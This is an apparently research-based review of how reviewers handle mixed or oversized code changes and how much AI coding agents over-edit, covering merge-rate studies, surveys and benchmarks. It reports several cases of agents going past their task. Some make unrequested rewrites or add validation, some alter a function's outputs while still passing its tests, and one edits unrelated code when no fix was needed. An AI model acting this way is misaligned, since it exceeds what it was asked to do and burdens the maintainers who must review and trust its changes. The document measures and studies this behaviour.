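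The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if splitting had no effect, and researchers conventionally treat a value below 0.05 as evidence of a real difference. Only the difference in false alarms, which were comments that reported a problem where there was none, meets that standard. For example, one reviewer of the combined pull request wrote that only one class used a certain method, when other classes in the same family used it too.

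Splitting the change made no detectable difference to how many bugs reviewers found, how long they took, or how well they understood the change. The researchers tested understanding by asking whether the change did each of four things, such as altering the game's display, and both groups generally answered correctly. Both groups also said the code was understandable and easy to navigate.

The groups did disagree about how the work was organized. Reviewers of the two pull requests were more likely to call the changes logically separated and well structured, and less likely to say they covered too many features. Some people in the other group asked, unprompted, for a split. One wrote, "Please make different commit for these two features."

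In the screen recordings, reviewers with two pull requests more often opened related files to see how the changed code fitted in, while those with one tended to judge only the changed lines. This is a plausible explanation for the difference in false alarms, but it rests on one researcher's notes on the recordings.

### What a sample of 28 could have missed

The experiment was too small to show that mixed changes do no harm to bug-finding. Reviewers of the single pull request found 1.4 of the three bugs on average, but individuals varied a lot. Given that variation, the published figures are compatible with reviewers finding anywhere from 0.8 fewer bugs each after splitting to about 0.4 more. A gain of 0.4 would be an improvement of more than a quarter, which most projects would welcome.

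With 14 people in each group, the experiment had about a four-in-five chance of detecting a true difference only if it was at least around 0.8 bugs per reviewer, more than half of what the average reviewer found. To have the same chance of detecting a 20% improvement, the researchers would have needed roughly 110 people in each group.

The result for time is just as imprecise. The average review took about 14 minutes, and the data are consistent with splitting saving five minutes or adding nearly four. Nearly everyone answered the four easy comprehension questions correctly, so that test had little chance of showing a real difference. The third planted bug had little chance of showing one either, because it was so hard to find that only one participant did.

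The positive finding is also fragile. The published averages imply that six of the 14 reviewers of the combined pull request each raised one false alarm, compared with one of the 14 who received two pull requests. Fisher's exact test, which suits such small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.08 for that difference. The researchers also chose not to adjust for the number of comparisons they made. If splitting had no effect and the six results in the table were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would still be about one in four.

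di Biase and colleagues list the extra suggested improvements among the benefits of splitting. The gap of 19 to 7 looks large, but the number of suggestions varied so much from person to person that a few talkative reviewers could have produced it. On this evidence, splitting may well reduce false alarms, and its effect on finding bugs is unknown.

### Other evidence on splitting and size

Tao and Kim tested splitting in a different way and got a more favourable result. They built a tool that divides a change into groups of related lines, and asked 18 computer science students to answer questions about 12 real mixed changes. Each student saw six changes in the usual file-by-file view and the other six divided into groups. Comparing each student's results between the two views removes much of the variation that affected the JPacman experiment.

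The students scored 9.4 on average with the divided changes and 7.9 with the ordinary ones (p = 0.01). They took about five minutes longer over the divided set, possibly because the display was new to them.

The experiment's design made some of this improvement almost inevitable. Several questions were about which issues a change addressed, or whether any of its lines didn't fit the general pattern, and these are much easier to answer when the display has already sorted the lines. The researchers also used only the changes that their tool had divided exactly as human judges did (54 out of 78). The experiment is therefore good evidence that a correct division helps people see what a mixed change contains, but weaker evidence about whether it helps them catch more bugs.

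This study doesn't really contradict the JPacman experiment. It measured fairly detailed understanding of small changes to unfamiliar projects, while the JPacman experiment used four simple questions about a program the participants had just been working on. Neither found that splitting changes saved time.

Microsoft researchers developed a similar tool, ClusterChanges, which groups edits by tracing where the code defines something and where it uses it. In *Helping Developers Help Themselves*, Barnett, Bird and colleagues (2015) evaluated it partly through a user study, in which developers found the division helpful during review. *Decomposing Composite Changes for Code Review and Regression Test* (2019) reports a similar verdict from PayPal engineers on another tool. These opinions carry some weight because they come from professionals looking at realistic work. But the professionals were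 judging whether the tools were helpful, and reviewers in the JPacman experiment also preferred separated changes yet did not find measurably more bugs in them.

The evidence on size gives more support to small changes. In *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*, Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli (2019) found that people review small changes significantly better than longer and more complex ones, according to di Biase and colleagues. If so, the 100 lines of JPacman changes may have been too few to overload anybody, a possibility di Biase and colleagues raise themselves. They also suggest that the harm could appear when a maintainer reviews many changes in a day, whereas their participants had just one sitting.

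### Separating unrelated edits from size

No published study appears to separate the effect of unrelated edits from the effect of size. The JPacman experiment kept the total number of lines the same, but it compared one combined pull request with two separate ones, each of which was both smaller and more focused. The comparisons at OpenStack and Qt mixed size with the type of work. This gap matters for training an agent. If only size bothers reviewers, a penalty on the number of changed lines would be enough. If unrelated edits bother them at any size, that penalty would miss a two-line input check that nobody wanted.

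An experiment could separate the effect of size from the effect of unrelated edits by using three versions of the same bug fix. The first would contain only the fix, at about 20 lines. The second would add 80 lines that the fix requires, such as updates to every call to a function whose inputs have changed. The third would instead add 80 lines of renames, formatting and other edits unrelated to the bug. Comparing the first two versions would show the effect of size, and comparing the two long versions would show the effect of unrelated edits at a fixed size.

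The hard part would be making the two sets of 80 lines equally difficult to read. The researchers could time a separate group of people reading each set and adjust the lines until the times matched. They would plant the same bug in the fix in all three versions, then record whether reviewers found it, how many false alarms they raised, how long they took, and whether they approved the change or asked for something to be removed. Each reviewer should see all three kinds of change, with a different fix and a different bug in each.

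A simpler experiment would measure only tolerance for unrequested changes. Everyone would review the same long version of the `total_due` fix, but with one of two task descriptions. One would describe only the wrong total. The other would also include requests for a clearer variable name, the new layout and an error when the count is below one. Since the code is the same, any difference in the verdicts would come from whether the extras were requested. Researchers could then repeat the experiment with each extra on its own, because a reviewer who accepts an unrequested rename may still refuse an unrequested change in behaviour.

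Ideally the reviewers would be maintainers working on their own projects. None of the participants in the JPacman experiment was a core developer of the game, and di Biase and colleagues think that core developers might find tangled changes more jarring and reject them. If maintainers vary as much as those participants did, the three-version experiment would need about 110 reviews of each version for a good chance of detecting a 20% difference in bugs found. If each maintainer reviewed six changes, that would take around 55 maintainers.

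## How reviewers respond to oversized and mixed changes by coding agents

Projects merge a smaller share of agent-written pull requests than of human-written ones, and the agent-written ones they don't merge tend to be larger. This evidence doesn't show that reviewers reject agents' pull requests for changing too much, partly because agents' pull requests were about the same size as people's in the largest comparison.

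### The AIDev dataset

Most of the studies draw on AIDev, a collection of agent-written pull requests from public GitHub repositories. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2025) introduced the first version, which holds 456,535 pull requests from five agents (OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code) up to 22 June 2025. A later release has 932,791 pull requests from 116,211 repositories, according to *VeeReview* (2026). Several studies use a selection of 33,596 pull requests from repositories with more than 100 stars. These date from December 2024 to July 2025, so they show how reviewers treated the agents of that time.

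Li and colleagues identified agents' pull requests by the traces agents leave. Codex, Copilot and Cursor put their names at the start of branch names, Devin opens pull requests from its own account, and Claude Code adds a line naming it as co-author. If a developer renames the branch or deletes the line, the search misses the pull request, which may be placed in a human comparison group and would make agents and people look more alike than they are. The data also excludes private code. *Who Approved This?* (2026) describes agents that worked through employees' own accounts in a startup's private repository, where account names would not identify them.

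Codex accounts for 90% of the dataset's first version and 65% of its popular-project selection, so pooled figures for "agents" mostly reflect Codex in its first few months. This matters because merge rates differ widely between agents. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) found that projects had merged 83% of the pull requests from Codex, 65% from Cursor, 59% from Claude Code, 54% from Devin and 43% from Copilot. The overall rate was 71%, but without Codex it would be 51%.

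### The same developers with and without Claude Code

Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025) made a closer comparison in *On the Use of Agentic Coding*. They searched for pull requests from February 2025, when Claude Code was released, to the end of April whose descriptions contained "Generated with Claude Code". They matched 567 of these, from 157 projects, with 567 pull requests that the same developers had opened in the same projects without the tool. To find enough matches, they included some human pull requests from as far back as April 2024.

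| Result | With Claude Code | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Merged | 83.8% | 91.0% |
| Median time to merge | 1.23 hours | 1.04 hours |
| Median files changed | 2 | 2 |
| Median lines added | 48 | 24 |
| Median lines deleted | 7 | 8 |
| Median length of description | 355 words | 56 words |
| Several purposes (sample of merged pull requests) | 39.9% | 12.2% |
| Merged without revision (share of all merged) | 54.9% | 58.5% |

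The matching removes differences between developers and between projects, but developers still chose which jobs to give the agent. They used it more for refactoring, documentation and tests, and less for routine housekeeping. Some of the extra lines may therefore come from the type of work.

The figures for pull requests with several purposes come from a hand-sorted sample of 213 agent-written and 221 human pull requests. Projects ask for many of these combinations. The most common were a feature, a refactoring or a bug fix together with tests. Google, for example, usually wants a fix and its test in the same change.

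Tests can't explain the whole gap, though. Watanabe and colleagues labelled 40 of the 213 agent-written pull requests as containing test work. Even if all 40 had several purposes only because of their tests, that leaves 45 others (21%) with more than one purpose, compared with at most 27 of the 221 human-written ones (12%). Documentation probably explains some of the remaining gap, since it is also good practice to update the manual along with the code. The published figures don't show how many of the 45 contained unrelated work.

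The sample also contained only merged pull requests, so the 39.9% figure can't show whether having several purposes made a pull request more likely to be rejected.

Projects rejected 92 of the agent-written pull requests and 51 of the human-written ones. For 59 of the 92, nobody gave a reason. Watanabe and colleagues list size among the main reasons for the rest, but it accounted for only three rejections (3.3% of the 92). In one of them, a maintainer of the drawing program SolveSpace closed a large pull request "in favor of smaller, more focused PRs." The 3.3% share is higher than the 0.3% that earlier researchers found at Mozilla and Eclipse, but three cases are too few to support a conclusion, and nobody categorized the human rejections for comparison.

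Revision was about equally common in the two groups. Watanabe and colleagues counted a pull request as unrevised if it had a single commit when merged, which misses revisions made by amending the original commit and uploading it again. Among the 214 merged agent-written pull requests that gained commits, 48% received bug fixes, 29% documentation, 27% refactoring, 23% style corrections and 16% tests. A pull request could receive more than one of these. Claude co-authored revisions in 41% of the 214.

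None of the categories covers the removal of unnecessary code. If a reviewer asked for an unrelated edit to be removed, the revision would probably count as refactoring or style. In the median pull request, the revisions changed almost as many lines as the original submission (94%, against 121% for the human pull requests). Review evidently involved a good deal of further work, but the data can't show how much of it was removing unnecessary code.

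### Size and merging across five agents

Ehsani and colleagues studied all 33,596 pull requests in AIDev's popular-project selection and measured the relation between size and merging with Cliff's delta. If one merged and one unmerged pull request are picked at random, Cliff's delta is the probability that the merged one is larger minus the probability that it is smaller. For changed lines, it was -0.17, which means that, leaving ties aside, always guessing that the larger pull request was the unmerged one would be right 58.5% of the time. For the number of files, it was -0.10, which gives 55%.

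These relationships are weak, and other factors may contribute to them. Nearly a quarter of the "unmerged" pull requests were still open when the data were collected, so nobody had rejected them yet. The type of work also matters, since projects merged 84% of documentation changes but only 64% of bug fixes and 55% of performance improvements. An analysis by Destefanis and colleagues found that larger changes were less likely to merge for every agent, so pooling unlike agents doesn't fully explain the relationship.

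Ehsani and colleagues also fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of merging change with each characteristic while the others stay fixed. The odds are the probability of merging divided by the probability of not merging, about 2.5 for these pull requests. The researchers write that each additional changed line lowers the odds by about 1%, but their coefficient gives a far smaller effect.

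The coefficient for changed lines is -0.0000028. In this kind of model, one more line multiplies the odds by e raised to that power:

e^(-0.0000028) = 0.9999972

Each extra line therefore lowers the odds of merging by 0.00028%, so it takes about 3,590 lines to lower them by 1%. The published table gives the odds ratio as 99%, which probably led to the mistaken figure of 1% per line. If that figure were right, an extra 100 lines would cut the odds by 63%, and a pull request with a 71% chance of merging would drop to 48%.

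The same calculation gives 0.11% for each additional file and 15% for each failed automated check. In this model, one failed check has the same negative effect as 56,000 extra lines.

Size may still matter. In the model, going from 10 lines to 1,010 has the same effect as going from 100,000 to 101,000. Pull requests in the dataset vary in size by several orders of magnitude, so a few enormous ones can shrink the estimated effect of size for all the others. The model also controls for the number of files and failed checks, which tend to increase with size. Using the logarithm of the number of lines would have been a better test. The regression gives no reason to expect that cutting 50 lines from an agent's pull request will noticeably improve its chances.

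Pham and Ghaleb (2026), in *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, compared the same agent-written pull requests with human ones, excluding those still open. The median agent-written pull request changed 90 lines and the median human one 88, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The agents' pull requests touched three files, compared with four for the human ones. Projects merged 76.8% of the agents' pull requests and 82.8% of the human ones. The study found no significant relationship between the number of files a pull request touched and whether it was merged.

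Pham and Ghaleb's result on size differs from that of Watanabe and colleagues, who found that agent-written pull requests added twice as many lines as human ones. Both results may be right, because Watanabe and colleagues compared agent and human pull requests from the same developers, using one agent, while Pham and Ghaleb compared pull requests from different people, with most of the agent ones coming from Codex. The mix of work also differed, with features making up 43% of the agents' pull requests and 28% of the human ones. But if typical agent and human pull requests are the same size, size can't explain much of the six-point gap in merge rates.

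### What reviewers say they need before approving

*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries, most of whom had reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests. Each person answered matching questions about pull requests written by people and those generated mainly by AI.

About 65% of respondents said they had less initial trust in AI-written changes than in human-written ones. The size of a change influenced initial trust for 45.0% of respondents when a person had written it and for 57.7% when an AI had. Size was the only cue on both lists that was significantly more common for AI-written changes. Reviewers may rely on it more because they have less other information to judge by. For human-written changes, 78% considered the author's track record, while for AI-written changes, 58% considered the expertise of the person prompting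 the AI and 32% considered the tool's reputation.

Reviewers also said they approve AI-written changes on different grounds. For a person's change, the most common reason they felt ready to approve was that tests covered the risky behaviour (41%). For an AI's change, it was that they had personally reasoned through the critical cases (55%, compared with 29% for a person's change). Unnecessary lines would therefore add more review time to an AI's change. A reviewer who trusts the tests might skim a colleague's rename, but one who feels obliged to work through the code has to read all of it.

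Sixty-one percent of respondents wanted more evidence for AI-written changes. If part of a change was probably fine but they couldn't verify it in time, 44% would block an AI's pull request until the question was settled, and 19% would block a person's. Of the 158 respondents who explained why AI-written changes were harder to approve, 27% (42 people) mentioned large scope or volume, and 41% mentioned missing knowledge of the project.

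However, when reviewers were asked what would help them most at the start of a review, 40% chose smaller, staged pull requests for human authors and 34% chose them for AI. The difference could be due to chance, but these results don't suggest that reviewers want small changes from agents more than from people.

### What reviewers point to

Unlike the survey, which recorded what people say they do, *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) examined what reviewers wrote in comments on pull requests opened between December 2024 and the end of September 2026. A program looked up the names in each comment and checked whether they referred to existing code that the pull request hadn't touched. Of 92,042 comments on agent-written pull requests, 6.5% referred to such code.

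One reviewer's entire comment was "Use rootedParentOf util function." The project already had this function in another file. Such a comment can make a change smaller, because the agent can delete its own version and call the existing one. Other comments make a change larger. About 11% of the files that reviewers named were among those the pull request had changed by the time it closed or the data ended. Reviewers may therefore have requested some of the edits that make an agent's change look wide-ranging.

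With each tenfold increase in a repository's size, the odds that a comment pointed to outside code rose by about 40%, both on agents' pull requests and on human ones in the same repositories. Farrag found no robust difference between the two groups. The shares of comments that pointed to outside code are hard to compare directly because the program detected 59% of such references on agents' pull requests but only 39% on human ones.

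Farrag's program didn't search for requests to remove unrelated edits, so the study doesn't show whether agents receive more of them. Ehsani and colleagues quote a maintainer who told one agent's operator, "This is a LOT to review, would really prefer smaller granular PRs." They classified the rejection under unwanted features because their scheme had no category for size.

### Stricter reviewers or larger changes

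*Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reviewers judge the same code more harshly when it has an AI label, as they would if they held agents to a stricter standard simply for being agents. In late 2025, 447 software engineers at Microsoft each reviewed four pieces of code, with randomly assigned labels that gave the author's seniority and whether the author had used AI.

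The AI label had no detectable effect on ratings of the code or its author's competence. The estimated effect on competence ratings was -0.03 on a standardised scale (95% confidence interval -0.13 to 0.06), while a senior job title raised them by 0.18. Rahman and colleagues cite a similar experiment by Singh and colleagues, in which labelling a revision as AI-written had no clear effect on whether 385 developers accepted it.

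Other experiments did find a penalty. At a Chinese technology company, reviewers rated engineers who had used AI as 9% less competent, but nearly all of the effect came from reviewers who hadn't adopted AI themselves, whereas almost everyone in the Microsoft study used AI to write code. The Microsoft labels also described a person who had used AI as a tool, so someone was still responsible for the result. In the survey, 29% of respondents gave unclear ownership as a reason to pause a review when an AI had written the change, compared with 15% when a person had. Reviewers may therefore care more about whether someone is responsible for the code than about who wrote it. Neither of the recent experiments tested a pull request that an agent had opened on its own.

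Merge records are a poor test of how strict reviewers are because many merges involve no separate reviewer. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) reports that, among merged pull requests, the submitter did the merging for 78% of agent-written ones and 58% of human-written ones. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) found that, among merged fixes to slow code, people had merged their own agent's work in 81% of cases for Codex, 84% for Claude Code and 95% for Cursor. Such merges may reflect the developer's satisfaction with the agent, but they don't show that an independent reviewer approved the change.

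On balance, neither size nor the AI label explains much of the gap in merge rates between agents' and people's pull requests. Agents' pull requests were about as long as people's in the largest comparison, and the AI label alone had little effect on reviewers who use AI themselves. Failed checks, the choice of tasks and developers losing interest in their agent's work are more plausible causes. Reviewers may still be less tolerant of unrequested edits when agents make them. The survey didn't cover this, and merge records can't settle it because their counts of changed lines don't separate the lines the task required from the rest.

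No published study appears to report merge rates or the scope of changes separately for agents released in the second half of 2026. Farrag's comments extend into that period but aren't broken down by agent version. Lamb's examples from DataFusion show that maintainers were still trimming some pull requests that autumn.

A useful experiment would vary the stated author and the presence of unrelated edits independently. Maintainers would review either a plain bug fix or the same fix with some unrelated edits, presented as coming from a person, a person who had used an agent, or an agent with nobody named as responsible. If both versions did worse when attributed to an agent than to a person, reviewers would be stricter with agents in general. If only the version with unrelated edits did worse, they would be less tolerant of such edits from agents in particular. If the stated author made no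 difference, the gap in real projects would have to come from what agents submit or how their operators handle the review.

Detecting a fall in the approval rate from 80% to 70% between two versions would take about 290 reviews of each, if every review came from a different person. Testing whether the extra edits lower approval more for agents than for people would take roughly twice as many per version. Researchers could start more easily with existing records. They would keep only pull requests decided on by someone other than the submitter or the agent's operator, and compare agents with people on the same kind of task in the same project. They would still need a way to measure how much of each change was unnecessary.

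## Measuring whether an agent changed more than the task needed

Measuring over-editing requires knowing how small the change could have been, which nobody knows for most real bugs. The developers' own fix is an obvious but imperfect baseline, because developers also make unrelated changes. A computer could in principle try every subset of the edits and keep the smallest one that passes the tests, but the number of subsets doubles with each extra edit. That smallest subset may also leave out something the task needed.

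Some researchers avoid the problem by introducing the bugs themselves, or by giving agents bugs that somebody has already fixed. Others split finished changes into pieces and check which ones are needed for the tests to pass.

### Planting the fault

In a benchmark published in September 2026, Zhu and colleagues took 400 working Python functions from BigCodeBench, a public collection of programming problems with tests, and used a program to damage each one in one or two places. For example, the program flipped a comparison, moved the end of a range by one, or replaced a plus with a minus. The researchers kept a damaged function only if it failed its tests. The known smallest fix is to undo the damage. In half of the tasks, this fix changes only one token (a name, number, operator or punctuation mark), and it never changes more than two lines. The functions average about ten lines.

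Call the damaged function C, the original G and the model's repair M. The distance d between two versions is the smallest number of tokens that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other, divided by the token count of the longer version. Comments and formatting don't count. The excess edit distance is

E = d(M, C) - d(G, C)

Suppose the damaged function has 100 tokens and the smallest fix replaces one of them. A model instead produces a 160-token function that is 80 token edits away from the damaged one:

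d(G, C) = 1/100 = 0.01

d(M, C) = 80/160 = 0.50

E = 0.50 - 0.01 = 0.49

Dividing by the length of the longer version makes the distance grow more slowly as rewrites get larger. Adding 100 tokens to a 100-token function gives a distance of 0.50, and adding 300 gives only 0.75. The score also depends on the length of the code, since ten unnecessary tokens raise it far more in a short function than in a long file. E is therefore best for comparing repairs of the same function.

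The second measure, added cognitive complexity, covers the code's structure. A function's cognitive complexity score rises with each branch or loop, and rises faster when they are nested. The researchers subtract the original function's score from the repair's.

The table shows both measures for versions of the `total_due` fix. The body of the faulty function has 21 tokens, and the smallest fix deletes two of them, the minus sign and the 1.

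| Version | Token edits | Excess edit distance | Added complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-line fix | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Fix and rename | 5 | 0.14 | 0 |
| Fix and input check | 12 | 0.32 | 1 |
| Long version with all three extras | 15 | 0.42 | 1 |
| `return sum(amounts[:count])` | 18 | 0.76 | -1 |

The new layout adds nothing to either score. The last version has by far the highest excess, although it is the shortest and simplest code in the table. E measures how much of the existing code an author changed, not how much code the author added or whether the result is better.

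Zhu and colleagues checked their measures against the judgement of three developers with five to ten years' experience, who compared 100 pairs of repairs without knowing which models had written them. Both repairs in a pair fixed the same function and passed its tests. Where a majority had a preference, they found the repair with the lower E easier to review in 94.8% of pairs and more faithful to the original in 96.9%. Added complexity matched their choices only about 70% of the time.

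This is good evidence that E can rank two repairs of one function. It doesn't show how high E has to be before a reviewer objects, because the developers compared repairs without saying whether they would accept them. One annotator also examined 100 correct repairs with high scores and found unnecessary edits in 79. Another 17 were false alarms, because they were legitimate alternative fixes, and four were unclear.

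### How much models over-edit by default

The table gives results for some of the models, all with reasoning switched on, when the prompt didn't ask for a small change. The last two columns are averages over the repairs that passed the tests.

| Model | Functions repaired | Excess edit distance | Added complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91% | 0.07 | 0.11 |
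| Grok 4.3 | 86% | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86% | 0.14 | 0.50 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 85% | 0.15 | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 76% | 0.27 | 0.92 |
| GPT-5.5 | 82% | 0.30 | 1.02 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72% | 0.39 | 2.31 |

GPT-5.5's repairs contained four times as much excess change as Claude Opus 4.7's. Both models date from the first half of 2026. Newer models have since surpassed them but appear to have no published scores on this benchmark.

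The set-up may exaggerate how much unneeded change the same models would make as agents. The prompt ended with "Fix and complete my function", and the word "complete" arguably invites additions. The models also had to write out the whole function again, whereas an agent can edit one line of a file in place. The wording clearly matters, since asking the models to keep as much of the original code as possible lowered the average excess across 50 model settings from 0.195 to 0.131.

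The researchers had GPT-5.5 sort 530 correct repairs with an excess of at least 0.5 by what the extra code did. A repair could fall into more than one category. About 64% added broad validation or fallbacks, 63% solved the problem afresh instead of repairing the existing solution, and 24% added features such as extra labels on a chart.

More worryingly, 35% changed the function's outputs or side effects. One function was supposed to write each record on its own line, but GPT-5.5's repair collected all the records into a single list and still passed the tests. This category is the least certain, because five models that independently labelled a sample agreed only moderately on which repairs belonged in it.

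Larger models don't reliably make smaller edits. In the Qwen2.5-Coder family, the excess rose from 0.108 for the 14-billion-parameter model to 0.127 for the 32-billion-parameter model, although the larger models generally repaired more functions. Reasoning left GPT-5.5's excess at 0.30 but raised its added complexity from 0.79 to 1.02, while it slightly improved both measures for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

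### What share of the edited lines were needed

*Precise Debugging Benchmark* (Chai et al., 2026) also plants faults in working programs, but it counts lines instead of tokens. Its main measure, edit-level precision, is the share of a model's edited lines that needed editing. The long version of the `total_due` fix would score about 10%, since it changes roughly ten lines to correct one. A companion measure, bug-level recall, is the share of planted bugs that the model fixed.

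A program in this benchmark can contain up to four bugs, so the researchers have to judge each repair separately. They take the correct program, replace the lines at one bug's location with the model's version, and run the tests. If the tests pass, the model gets credit for that bug. They also look for the smallest part of the model's edit that still works, and allow it to be a line or two longer than the known fix, so that the score penalizes rewrites but not slightly longer repairs.

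The main set has 5,751 programs with single-line bugs. Even when instructed to make minimal edits, the top model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, reached only 71.8% precision. GPT-5.1-Codex scored 39.7%, although it passed the tests slightly more often than Claude. The models would score somewhat higher on an ordinary mix of bugs, because the researchers removed 1,838 programs that at least seven of the nine models repaired perfectly.

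Chai and colleagues tested newer models on 484 harder programs, nearly half of them from real code repositories. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both reached 77.8% precision, compared with 60.9% for GPT-5.5, though GPT-5.5 passed the tests more often than Claude Opus 4.7 (84.3% versus 75.8%). Zhu and colleagues ranked these three models in a similar order using different faults and a different formula, so the gap between them is probably real.

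When models worked as agents that could run the tests, read the error messages and try up to three times, they repaired more programs, but their precision didn't generally improve. Claude Code, a full coding agent, reached only about 50% precision.

The precision scores agreed fairly well with ratings by experienced Python programmers (a rank correlation of 0.72). But when Chai and colleagues examined successful repairs with imperfect precision, they found that 1.9% had lost marks for changes a maintainer might well have welcomed, because they fixed genuine bugs already present in the supposedly correct programs.

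### When the right change is none

A bug report can stay open after somebody has fixed the bug. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) tests agents in this situation with a benchmark called FixedBench. It uses 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real issues from Python projects with the developers' fixes and tests. An agent normally receives the original issue and the code from before the fix, but in FixedBench the code already includes the developers' fix as its latest commit.

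When the code needs no change, any edit to executable code counts as a failure, but the agent may add tests, comments or documentation. Evaluators therefore don't have to estimate the smallest fix.

The five models, all available by spring 2026, made unnecessary edits in 35% to 65% of cases. The next table shows how often two of them did so under different instructions.

| Instruction | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
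|---|---|---|
| The issue alone | 35.0% | 39.5% |
| Edit the code to address the issue | 43.5% | 63.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 34.5% | 52.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, and change nothing if it is gone | 19.5% | 11.5% |

Asking an agent to reproduce the bug wasn't enough to prevent unnecessary edits. Under the last two instructions, Sonnet recognized that the bug was gone about equally often (in 80% and 81% of runs), but it edited the code much less when told it could stop. Extra reasoning had no significant effect on GPT-5.4 mini. A blog post by ETH SRI, the laboratory behind FixedBench, describes a run in which GLM-5 found that the reported bug was already fixed, then mistakenly identified another bug in unrelated code and edited that code to fix it.

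However, permission to change nothing made the agents more likely to leave a failed fix in place. The researchers also prepared 150 tasks in which a weaker model had already attempted a fix and got it wrong. Given only the issue, Sonnet left the faulty code alone in 71% of these tasks and GPT-5.4 mini in 77%. With permission to change nothing, the figures rose to 81% and 94%. The same permission didn't noticeably reduce the number of bugs the agents fixed on ordinary tasks, where nobody had attempted a fix.

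An agent that never edited anything would get a perfect score on FixedBench, so the benchmark is useful only alongside tasks that do need a change. The scoring is also strict, since fixing a similar problem that the issue didn't describe counts as a failure, even if that problem is a real bug. Sonnet did this in 87% of the runs where it made unnecessary edits, like an author who repairs `total_paid` while working on `total_due`.

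### Taking finished changes apart

Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) report the newest scores in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, which studies whole patches to real projects instead of planted faults. They collected 7,660 successful patches by 18 models, including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and split each patch into blocks of neighbouring changed lines. They then undid one block at a time and reran the task's tests. If the tests failed, the patch needed that block. They did the same with the developers' own fixes.

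On SWE-bench Verified, the typical model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developers did. Most of the difference was in test files, and outside them the ratio was 1.09. Of the edits that the task's tests didn't require, 61% were to test files, 13% to documentation and 21% to code.

On average, 88.7% of the code blocks in an agent's patch were needed to pass the tests, compared with 86.4% in a developer's. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 90.0%, GPT-6 Astra 88.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash 76.5%. Agents and developers were about equal on DeepSWE, a set of longer tasks in five programming languages, at 79.7% and 78.5%. Models that solved more DeepSWE tasks tended to leave more unneeded code.

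These results look much better for agents than the earlier ones, and newer models working in real projects may make fewer unneeded changes. But the method misses some over-editing. It treats neighbouring changed lines as a single block, so the long version of the `total_due` fix would count as one block. Because undoing that block brings the bug back, the patch would get a perfect score despite its unneeded rename and input check. Half of the developers' patches and 62% of Claude Sonnet 5's had only one block. In patches with more than one, about a quarter of the blocks weren't needed to pass the tests, whether an agent or a developer had written them.

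The tests also miss some changes that the task needed. Goel and colleagues had a language model write short scripts that ran the code with and without each apparently unneeded block. Of 3,559 such blocks from agents, 89% changed what the program did. In 36% of the total, the developers' fix behaved like the agent's full patch, so the block was probably useful but untested. In 45%, the developers' fix behaved like the agent's patch without the block, which suggests that nobody had asked for the change.

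Counting the probably useful blocks as needed raises the developers' score to 97.0% and the agents' to only 92.5%. This reverses the earlier result, but the comparison isn't neutral because it uses the developers' fix to decide what was useful. If any change in behaviour counts as needed, agents again score slightly higher. The study therefore doesn't establish whether agents over-edit more than people, although it shows large differences between models.

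### Tests, documentation and fixes in the wrong place

Zhu and colleagues compare only the bodies of functions, and FixedBench excludes tests and documentation. Neither shows whether an agent wrote the test that a project expects with a bug fix, or whether it wrote 200 lines of tests for a one-line change. Some of the extra tests are useful, but a reviewer still has to read them. When Goel and colleagues planted small bugs in the patched code, the agents' new tests caught 68% of them, compared with 46% for the existing tests in the same files.

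Other editing benchmarks have the same gap. *Edit, But Verify* (Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur, 2026) audits CanItEdit and EDIT-Bench, which give a model some code and a written request to change it. Neither contains any documentation, build or routine maintenance tasks, although these make up 31.4% of people's pull requests in the AIDev data. The paper also examines 39 EDIT-Bench problems whose tests ran less than three-quarters of the edited lines. In 59% of them, the tests wouldn't have caught changes outside the part the user asked to edit.

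A change can also be the wrong size because it is in the wrong place. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) examines 12 tasks that no agent had solved, though each had a short fix. In one, the plotting library Matplotlib doubled a figure's resolution each time it reloaded the figure from a saved copy. The agent adjusted the display code in four files, while the developers changed three lines in the code that saves the figure. Trimming the agent's patch wouldn't have helped, because the patch treated the symptom. In other projects, the larger repair may be better. DataFusion's maintainers, for example, preferred a general redesign to a series of special cases.

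None of these benchmarks measures whether a maintainer would object to a particular edit. Goel and colleagues have prepared a study in which people would label 80 blocks as required, over-editing or unsure, but so far only two language models have labeled them. The models agreed on 72 of the 80 blocks.

### Auditing a real pull request

For a real pull request, an auditor can combine these methods with some reading and label each edit. An edit is "required" if the task isn't done without it, "supporting" if the project expects it to accompany such a change, and "unrelated" otherwise, even if it is an improvement.

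1. Before opening the diff, write down what the issue asks for and anything that reviewers requested later.
2. Split the diff into edits with one purpose each. A single edit may be scattered over several lines, and one line may contain two edits.
3. Undo each edit completely and run the tests, including any new ones. If they fail because the original problem has returned, label the edit required. Then try a smaller version of it, since a required edit can still be larger than necessary.
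4. If the tests still pass, look for an input that gives a different result with and without the edit. If the task calls for that difference, the edit is required even though no test covers it.
5. Among the remaining edits, label as supporting any tests, documentation or other material that the project expects with this kind of change. Label the rest unrelated.
6. For each unrelated edit, note whether it changes what the program does and, separately, whether the project would normally tolerate it.

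Here is the result for the long version of the `total_due` fix, together with its test.

| Edit | Tests after undoing it | Effect on behaviour | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
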